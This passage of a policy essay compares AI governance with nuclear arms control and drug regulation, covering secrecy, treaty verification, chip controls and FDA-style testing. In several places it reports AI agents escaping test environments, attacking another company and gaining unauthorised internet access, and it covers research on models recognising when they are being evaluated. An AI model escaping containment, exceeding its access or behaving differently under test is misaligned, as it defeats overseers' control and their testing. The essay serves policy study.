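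Gibbons acknowledges that the companies have taken modest steps. Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users, so that they could fix software weaknesses, and OpenAI delayed its most advanced model. But governments do not always welcome restraint. Anthropic lost a Defense Department contract because it would not drop its concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, which courts have called unlawful.

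A government could remove the commercial pressure by becoming the only customer, as it is for warheads. Everyone else would then lose the benefits of the most capable models, and that government alone would control them. Gibbons proposes less drastic measures. She wants oversight of every company and stricter security for tests, and thinks public safety may also require delaying releases and strictly limiting AI systems that improve themselves.

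### Systems that change quickly and act on their own

An AI system, unlike a warhead, can search for flaws in the controls placed on it, so safeguards that would stop a thief may not contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to complete their task. Gibbons concludes that surety appears much easier for nuclear weapons than for AI.

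Because an AI system can act alone, whoever has custody of it may not control it. The nuclear rule of human responsibility still applies, and is arguably more important. The former officer writing in Townhall would keep a named person accountable for the most dangerous systems and require dual control wherever the harm is irreversible.

The risk of losing control of AI complicates the comparison with a nuclear standoff between two rivals. Oppenheimer compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, suspects that this is too optimistic for AI. He prefers the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves first loses, because he thinks it captures the danger of losing control. But Chicken involves two drivers, and a developer could lose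 control of its own system even without any rivals. A truce between the United States and China would remove a reason to hurry, but it wouldn't solve that problem.

Makrehchi thinks that traditional treaties may be too slow for AI, which has lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology and spreads faster. Rules about conduct last longer than a list of today's dangerous models, which would soon be out of date. Klyman and Piliero give the example of the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricts dangerous behaviour, such as manoeuvring too close to the other side's ships, without limiting the ships' technology. They suggest adapting its advance-notice requirement to large AI training runs.

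### How well did nuclear governance work?

Most of these objections concern AI. The September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article that Digi24 summarised, and that the Azerbaijani site Minval published in Russian translation, also argues that people who hold up nuclear governance as a model overrate it.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today. The *Foreign Affairs* article attributes this to causes other than the treaties and inspectors that admirers of the non-proliferation system credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under American pressure, which included promises of protection and trade and a threat to end military support. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes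 of Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built the bomb because they were determined enough to withstand the pressure.

Not all of these causes carry over to AI. American pressure worked on governments that relied on American protection, but China does not rely on it. Cost may keep many states from building the most advanced systems, but Klyman and Piliero list falling cost as one way AI differs from nuclear weapons. A government that adopted only inspections would reproduce just one cause of the limited spread of nuclear weapons, and perhaps not the main one. Inspections would still be useful, because a state that gives up a weapon over its cost wants to know whether its neighbours have done the same.

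The article also casts doubt on the common view that arms control, hotlines and careful deterrence explain the 81 years without nuclear war. It says that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were one or two decisions away from nuclear war, and a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. If luck helped prevent war, there is no guarantee that similar arrangements would work for AI. However, the comparison becomes more useful as a warning, because even governments that understood the danger came close to disaster.

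### The missing Hiroshima

The article's other main point is that AI has not had an event like Hiroshima, which turned fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. These incidents caused alarm in Washington, but they are remote from most people's lives and have not led to large-scale damage. According to the article, they are unlikely to create the lasting pressure needed for a system of oversight, but the world cannot wait for something worse. Klyman and Piliero also describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

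This is a serious objection to expecting governments to act on AI as they eventually did on the bomb. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. The bombing also showed other governments what the weapon could do, and Joseph Stalin stepped up the Soviet programme within weeks. An AI disaster could likewise lead governments both to seek controls and to speed up their own programmes, especially if it were a successful attack that other states wanted to be able to repeat.

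There may also never be a single event of this kind. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, suggests that today's danger is less like nuclear war than nuclear winter, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. It warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of an attack risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. If the harm from AI builds up slowly, governments will have to act on forecasts and partial evidence, as they have had to with nuclear winter, which scientists know only from models.

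## What does the history of nuclear control suggest for AI?

Physicists first tried to control nuclear technology by keeping the science secret, before anyone had built a bomb. After the Second World War, diplomats proposed putting the technology under an international authority. When that failed, governments settled for a treaty, inspectors and controls on nuclear material. People have drawn lessons for AI from all of these attempts.

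### Szilard's secrecy and the Manhattan Project's leaks

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If splitting one atom releases two neutrons, and each of these splits another atom, the energy released grows extremely fast. He saw that this could make a bomb, told few people, and patented the idea in 1934. Katja Grace later studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her conclusions, Szilard may have meant the patent either to hide the technology or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither.

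Secrecy became urgent in early 1939, when physicists learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom. By March, experiments in New York and Paris had shown that each split released about two neutrons. Leo Szilard recalled having little doubt that "the world was headed for grief" (quoted by OSTI, the US government's office for scientific information). He and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the results. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to withhold results, and his team published in March and April. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that a week after the April paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

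One refusal can defeat a voluntary agreement to keep quiet. The same is true in AI, where a single developer can undo everyone else's restraint by publishing a method or releasing its weights. But Joliot-Curie's silence would probably not have delayed others for long, because he, Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of the news of fission getting out.

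Szilard later succeeded in persuading Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Secrecy alone does not explain why the Germans failed to correct their error, because Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in a prominent journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice.

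The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, gave the Soviets a summary of Britain's bomb research at about the time American scientists first saw it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years. The secrecy itself was also a clue, because in 1940 the Soviets guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when they saw that well-known physicists had stopped publishing in journals.

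Ord concludes that an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would still lose its key ideas to rivals within roughly two months to two years. Such a developer could not count on building a powerful AI system first and then making it safe while still ahead, so safety research has to proceed alongside development. He concedes that the Soviets had unusual help from communist sympathisers and that other countries' spies achieved little.

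His lesson still holds despite that objection, because a developer cannot know in advance which kind of spy it faces, and a theft could also harm it more. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description in October 1945 but did not have a bomb until 1949 because it still had to produce the plutonium. A thief who copied a model's weights would face no such delay, although one who stole only the ideas would still need the compute to train a model.

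Secrecy can also make a race more dangerous. American scientists knew so little about the German programme that they feared an attack with radioactive poison, and by mid-1943 they had started theoretical work on such a weapon themselves. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021), cited by Hatz, make a related argument that secrecy can damage deliberation within organisations and the trust that cooperation requires.

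### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If so, the energy released might set off further fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe worked through the physics and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In 1946 three of the project's scientists reported that burning air would always lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it.

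People who want AI developers to calculate the chance of a catastrophe sometimes cite Compton, who supposedly said he would stop the project if the chance of ignition exceeded three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the figure to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She was writing 17 years after the event and paraphrased him rather than quoting him. She added that the calculated risk was slightly lower than that limit.

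This is weak evidence. When a professor of radiation physics repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that no such probability had ever existed, because ignition was impossible. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations. Horgan gives the number as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. The threshold might reflect something Compton said, but it should not serve as a precedent for how much risk a responsible project accepts.

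The fear itself is much better documented. Bethe (1946) was already responding to "much public discussion" of it in March 1946. It is less clear how certain the physicists should have been before the first test. Bethe remembered having no doubt, but Physics Today points out that nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei react, so the calculations could not strictly rule out ignition.

Ord is also uneasy because bomb scientists later miscalculated. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. He argues that if experts could make that mistake after years of work, their predecessors could have made one in 1942. The comparison is imperfect, since Bravo's designers overlooked a reaction, whereas the ignition study concluded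 that losses would exceed gains at any temperature. Still, wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking the study. Ord suggests that the project should have asked one team to argue against proceeding and another to repeat the analysis independently.

AI developers could adopt both practices now, but they could not make a comparable calculation, because no established theory shows the limits of what an AI system might do, as the physics of radiation does for ignition of the atmosphere.

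### The Baruch Plan

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. He won over Roosevelt, but Churchill refused. Ord observes that the offer would have given away little, since Soviet spies already had the secrets. A country with a lead in AI might likewise overestimate what it would give up by sharing information with a rival.

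The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a larger American proposal from March 1946, recommended an international authority that would control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. This was partly meant to make inspection easier. Inspectors would not have to work out what a country's enrichment plant was for, because any plant not run by the authority would be a violation.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. Under the terms he added, no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side gave way, and the talks stalled.

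Hatz draws on two studies of the Baruch Plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute it to growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. In their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they also warn that support for such radical schemes can be "tenuous and cynical". Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. It had some reason to be suspicious, because its spies had reported in February 1945 that the United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium.

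Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. This is a good test for AI agreements. A cap that let the leading country keep its best models and barred others from catching up would resemble Baruch's offer, although the gap between the United States and China in AI is much smaller than the American monopoly of 1946. But Joseph Stalin might have rejected even a fairer plan, because it would have required him to admit foreign inspectors and end his own bomb programme.

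Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), whom Hatz also reviews, still take the Acheson-Lilienthal concept seriously. They argue that emerging technologies may require something equally ambitious, even though states would have to give up some sovereignty.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was less ambitious. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. All parties kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and saw a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting them.

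The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks compliance through safeguards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they work. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure the material, compare the buildings with the declared layout and leave surveillance equipment in place. The agency looks for secret sites largely by investigating tips from national intelligence services.

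For decades the system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. Governments responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which makes it much easier for the agency to inspect a suspect location. Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system. That is encouraging, but few states are known to have seriously tried to cheat under it, and a successful violation might still be secret.

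Detecting a violation also does not guarantee that anyone will stop it. In 1992 the agency found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but the country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

OpenAI's founders have called for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Cullen O'Keefe (2024) has proposed an AI equivalent of the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, which Hatz describes, is modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-members. One objection is that the plan would divide the world into members and outsiders, also a long-standing complaint about the nuclear treaty.

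The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states are competing over compute, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong argument against modelling an AI treaty on the agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles. It is a weaker argument against the IAEA model, because the agency tracks nuclear material through civilian industry rather than counting weapons, and it doesn't limit how many power reactors a country can build. An AI agency could similarly track large data centres without limiting their number.

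Deciding what the agency should measure is harder, because AI has no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), research into a model's inner workings is not yet mature enough to settle a dispute between experts, let alone governments. An agency could therefore check how much compute a developer used more easily than whether the resulting model is dangerous.

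### Are chips like uranium?

Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues (2024) and O'Keefe for the idea that governments could control advanced chips the way they control nuclear material. Few suppliers make the chips, so a government that wants to slow a rival or enforce an agreement can watch a small number of factories instead of every laboratory.

The early history of uranium control is less encouraging than the comparison suggests. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. This hurt the Soviet programme, which saved about a year on its first plutonium reactor by using uranium it found in Germany. But lower-grade ore is too common for anyone to monopolise, so the advantage could not last.

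Processing was the more durable obstacle. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the form suitable for a bomb, and separating it took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Chips resemble enriched uranium more than ore, because their raw materials are common but few companies can manufacture them. But enrichment also became easier after the war, when small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work. Centrifuges were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Better training algorithms could similarly let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer chips than the rules assume.

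Chips are also harder to detect than uranium and plutonium, which instruments can identify by their radiation. An AI chip looks much like other electronics, so smugglers can hide it among them. A large cluster is easier to find because thousands of chips need a lot of power and cooling. A developer could try to avoid attention by splitting a training run among several sites or countries, and inspectors would then have to work out that the sites were part of the same run.

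The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest once a model has been trained. Each wartime uranium bomb took about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, but another copy of a model takes only storage space. Chip controls could not take a model away from a rival that already has it, but they could limit how many copies the rival runs or how long each one works on a problem, because running a copy requires chips.

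Controls on chips are therefore most useful before and during training. They can delay a competitor or give inspectors something to monitor, but they don't protect for as long as controls on the fissile material in a bomb.

### Could an AI treaty be verified?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

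*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with this dispute because no scientist could have calculated the right number. Each side had to decide how much uncertainty it would tolerate and how much spying it would risk by letting inspectors in. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects the same difficulty with AI.

Baker is more optimistic, but he considers only agreements on training that uses large numbers of specialised chips, with checks built into the chips. He also assumes that states already want an agreement. He compares the likely obstacles with ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. For example, governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. His rough calculations suggest that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than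 those states accept for nuclear safeguards.

His optimism also depends on two preparations. Engineers must develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments should start with a limited inspection system that they can expand later, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

Daley tests the idea on a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare training runs above a compute threshold. He starts from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's observation, also quoted by Lamberth and Scharre (2023), that the transparency needed to prove compliance can reveal vulnerabilities to an enemy. One data centre may serve a company's customers, its research and an intelligence agency, so records proving that a training run stayed below the threshold could also reveal how the company works or how quickly the country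 could mobilise its computing power.

Daley argues that better technology does not necessarily solve this, because AI that helps inspectors find violations can also help them extract secrets from the data. A country has to consider what future systems might extract from records it hands over today. If it responds by sharing less, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access.

Domestic opponents can then use the remaining doubt to raise the standard of proof. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how much it mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly point to a hypothetical training run spread across many sites.

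Baker and Daley differ in tone, but both think monitoring compute can work for now, and both want methods that prove compliance without revealing much else. Baker thinks research on such methods could make the remaining problems manageable. Daley calls it conjecture that they would work against a hostile state, and he expects political disputes even if they do.

Baker's nuclear precedents are more reassuring about revealing locations than about revealing methods. Detailed records of a training run might help a rival train better models, whereas knowing where a missile base is does not help it build better missiles. However, Daley's cycle of suspicion is a risk but not inevitable, because nuclear negotiators faced the same conflict between openness and secrecy and still reached several agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also recognises this conflict and the difficulty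 of proving that something has not happened, but considers verification potentially workable.

Political will may be the larger obstacle. Daley acknowledges that a country that expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to accept monitoring. The nuclear example has also weakened since Baker wrote. Rakotoarimanga (2026) reports in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that the New START treaty expired in February 2026, ending the last binding transparency arrangement for American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) find that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight, which they regard as a political choice.

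Any AI agreement would also have to work quickly. Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of joint testing, which companies and governments could begin before they agree on a treaty. Inspectors would have to monitor a training run while it was under way, because once the model had been trained and copied, it would be too late to prevent a violation. The agreement would also need penalties set in advance and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

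## Can AI be tested and approved as medicines are?

An inspector could find out how much compute a developer used without learning whether the finished model is safe. Medicine has institutions that assess the safety of each new product, so people who want domestic regulation of AI often compare AI to medicine. They may have either of two comparisons in mind. For centuries, doctors judged remedies by experience, and much of the AI industry still judges its products that way. Today a company must show in trials that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

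### Bloodletting and the limits of experience

In early nineteenth-century Paris, the physician François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and doctors applied leeches to the skin above the organ they suspected. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833, according to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*.

Bloodletting lasted partly because patients felt better after it. The Paris physician Pierre Louis described a young man with pneumonia who lost 25 ounces of blood soon after reaching the hospital. By the next day his pain had eased, and many people at his bedside thought the disease was gone. Louis examined his chest and found that the pneumonia had spread. An 1836 review of Louis's work, headed *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, adds that bloodletting quickly relieves breathlessness.

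Louis studied 77 previously healthy patients with pneumonia, comparing those first bled in the first four days of illness with those first bled later. He called the result "startling and apparently absurd": the early group was ill for about three days less, but 18 of its 41 patients died (44%), compared with 9 of the 36 in the late group (25%).

His evidence was weaker than it looks. The group bled early had nearly twice as many patients over 50, and the James Lind Library gives a p-value of 0.07, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, a digest of the time, noted that doctors had bled every patient. Louis could therefore compare early bleeding with late bleeding, but he couldn't compare either with no bleeding.

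In 1816, an army surgeon named Alexander Lesassier Hamilton reported a trial comparing treatment with and without bloodletting. *Alexander Lesassier Hamilton's 1816 report of a controlled trial of bloodletting* (Milne and Chalmers, 2015) describes how 366 sick soldiers went in rotation to three surgeons, only one of whom used bloodletting. He lost 35 patients, while the other two lost 2 and 4. If Hamilton's report is accurate, bloodletting did great harm.

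Such evidence did not end bloodletting quickly. *The 'bloody Moloch'* notes that a famous medical textbook still recommended it for pneumonia in 1942. According to *The Open Body Closed*, Swedish doctors gave up the practice without openly evaluating it, as people came to associate it with quacks.

AI companies also learn from experience, by releasing a model, hearing complaints and correcting it. This works for errors that are common, appear quickly and have an obvious cause, such as a chatbot citing a court case that doesn't exist. The harm from bloodletting was harder to notice, because it brought relief within a day and death perhaps a week later. Many pneumonia patients died anyway, so no single death showed that the treatment was harmful. An AI tutor that pupils enjoy but learn less from would be similarly hard to recognize as a mistake. The pupils would not complain, and a school would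 discover the problem only by comparing them with pupils who had no such tutor.

### How a drug reaches the market

Modern drug regulation requires that comparison. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls the system approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The paper's model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the numbers below are the FDA's own typical figures.

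1. The company studies the compound in the laboratory and in animals, then asks permission to test it on people. The FDA has 30 days to object.
2. In Phase 1, between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can look for toxic effects and find a safe dose.
3. In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, which gives a first idea of whether it works and more information on side effects.
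4. In Phase 3, between 300 and 3,000 patients take part, usually in a comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment.
5. The company submits all its data, and the FDA decides, typically within 6 to 10 months, whether it may sell the drug and for which conditions.
6. After approval, doctors and companies report suspected side effects. The FDA can demand more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

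About 70% of drugs pass Phase 1 trials, a third of those pass Phase 2, and 25–30% of the drugs that reach Phase 3 pass it, so about one in 15 passes all three.

The last step, follow-up after approval, is the weakest. Companies have less reason to hurry once a drug is approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

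The FDA gives companies much stronger incentives before it approves a drug than afterward. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts drug companies, which cannot enter the market without evidence, with technology companies, which treat fines as a routine expense. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's good opinion to get its next drug approved. The same should be true of AI developers, who also depend on continually releasing new models.

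### Thalidomide and Vioxx

American law took decades to reach this point. A 1906 act mainly regulated labels. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes how government chemists tested Clark Stanley's snake-oil liniment in 1916, found mostly mineral oil and had him fined $20. A 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, required companies to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a drug. But a company could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days.

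The German company Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in an estimated 10,000 babies, and the company withdrew it in late 1961. Few of the babies were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, delayed the drug's approval by repeatedly finding the evidence of its safety inadequate, which restarted the FDA's review period each time.

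In 1962 Congress passed a law that ended approval by default. It also required companies to prove in controlled studies that a drug works, although the problem with thalidomide had been safety. The thalidomide disaster gave reformers the votes for changes that some of them had already wanted.

Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, showed the limits of the new system. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, those taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Its maker, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart. In a later trial, patients taking Vioxx had about twice the risk of heart attack and stroke as those taking a placebo, and the difference appeared after 18 months of use. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between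 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The malformations caused by thalidomide were so unusual that individual doctors connected them with the drug. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had no particular reason to suspect the drug. Reports made after a drug goes on sale are a good way to detect unusual harms, but they often miss an increase in common ones. If AI systems made fraud or depression slightly more common, incident reports would probably miss the increase for the same reason.

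### How many tests rule out a rare disaster?

Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in a fraction p of patients, and n patients take it in a trial. If their reactions are independent, the chance that nobody has the reaction is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean trial became surprising, and usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

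(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

A Phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients and no fatal reactions therefore excludes death rates above about 1 in 1,000. A reaction that kills 1 patient in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of not appearing in that trial, yet it would kill 1,000 people if 10 million took the drug. Excluding a rate above 1 in a million would require about 3 million patients.

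Testing an AI model is cheaper than testing a drug, and a developer could run 3 million prompts. But a popular model gets far more use than a drug. If people send it 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in a million means 100 failures a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are wrong recipes. If a failure must not happen even once, the developer needs to show that the failure rate is well below one in the total number of requests the model will ever receive. Even showing that the expected number of disasters over the model's lifetime is below one would take about three times as many tests as the model will ever have real uses, with no failures in any of them.

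The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three million variations on a thousand prompts provide much less information than three million separate situations. In real use, attackers search for inputs that make a model fail, whereas patients don't search for foods that would make a drug lethal. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a trick that works on one copy works on all of them.

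Running many tests without a failure therefore cannot show that an AI disaster is rare enough. But developers can more easily test whether a model is able to cause one. If a model can write working attack software, a few hundred well-designed attempts should reveal it, and a regulator can then require precautions without knowing how often people would misuse the model.

Red teaming is also a search for the worst case, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators set for banks. They point out that testers try only the scenarios they can imagine, so the tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

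### Does it matter if nobody knows how it works?

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, more than 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation.

The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) by pointing out that medicine has often known that a treatment works before knowing why. Its early theories were also frequently wrong, such as Broussais's explanation for bloodletting. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation. However, he would restrict each system to the tasks for which it has been validated.

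In 2019 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain used aspirin to warn that relying on things we don't understand becomes riskier as they accumulate. He calls the gap between what works and what people understand "intellectual debt", because it saves effort now but may require more later. One unexplained drug is manageable. But when researchers don't know how drugs work, they can find bad combinations only by testing them, and 100 drugs form 4,950 pairs, not counting larger combinations. AI systems whose outputs feed into one another's decisions could raise the same problem.

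London's conclusion is sound for a program that reads X-rays, since a hospital can compare its answers with the diagnoses that later tests confirm. The conclusion applies to much less of what a general-purpose model does, because nobody can list all the tasks in advance and many have no agreed right answer. Aspirin was also easier to test, because it kept acting on the same human body in roughly the same doses. Testing an AI's behaviour can be enough when its use is narrow and resembles the test. To anticipate rare failures in unfamiliar situations, developers would need some understanding of how the model works, just as engineers use their understanding of structures to calculate that a bridge will survive a storm it has never been through.

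### A product that can recognise the trial

In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patient nor the doctor knows who is taking the drug, because expectations can change how patients feel and what doctors record. The drug itself cannot detect the trial, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes early work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often identify their precise purpose.

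In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched six models with freely available weights for an internal pattern of activity that separates test questions from ordinary conversations. At the best layer of every model, the pattern scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They then collected 3,000 answers per model to questions from an honesty test and had another AI model check them. It found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of the answers.

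An evaluator who relies on what a model writes would therefore miss much of what the model registers internally. But the internal measure is also unreliable. It barely predicted which answers would mention a test, and for most of the models it did little better than a random pattern. Test questions also differ from everyday chat in style and subject, so the measure may partly be detecting those differences rather than a notion of being tested.

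A model may also recognise a test without behaving better because of it. Heidari and colleagues did not measure whether their models were more honest under test than in use. When they artificially strengthened the internal pattern in four of the models, the models generally commented more often on being tested, so the pattern can at least affect what a model writes.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator has already declined to give an assessment of one frontier model's alignment, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

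If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, 3 million clean results put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests but not in use. Car regulators faced the same problem with Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI evaluators can similarly build tests from real conversations and keep monitoring after release, but nobody can safely try out a dangerous request under fully realistic conditions.

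### What is the product, and who bears the risk?

The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition in a stated group of patients. American doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, and often do, but the molecule stays the same. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI has an equally clear unit to regulate. Further training can change what a model does, and so can software that gives it tools or lets it act as an agent. Requiring a new trial after every change would halt most updates, but if regulators ignored small changes, their approval might end up covering a model quite different from the one they tested.

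The FDA has faced a version of this problem with AI in medical devices. It had authorised more than 800 such devices by 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI. A device maker can now submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan along with the device. This works because the device has one job, so the maker can check each update against it. An update to a general model could improve it at the tested tasks while making it worse at one that nobody checked.

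A patient who takes a drug usually accepts its risks in exchange for its benefits, and the regulator weighs the two for the same group of people. Thalidomide was an exception because it harmed children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Antibiotics are another because heavy use breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, which an ordinary trial does not measure. With advanced AI, harm to non-users may be the norm. For example, an AI-assisted attack could empty the bank account of someone who has never used AI. Customer satisfaction and consent are therefore poor guides to whether a model is acceptable, and a trial that follows only its users would miss much of the harm.

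AI may also need approval at an earlier stage than medicines do. A failed drug left on a shelf hurts nobody, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone could steal a model's weights before its release. They ask whether large training runs should need approval too. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, before any sale that a regulator could have blocked.

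### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

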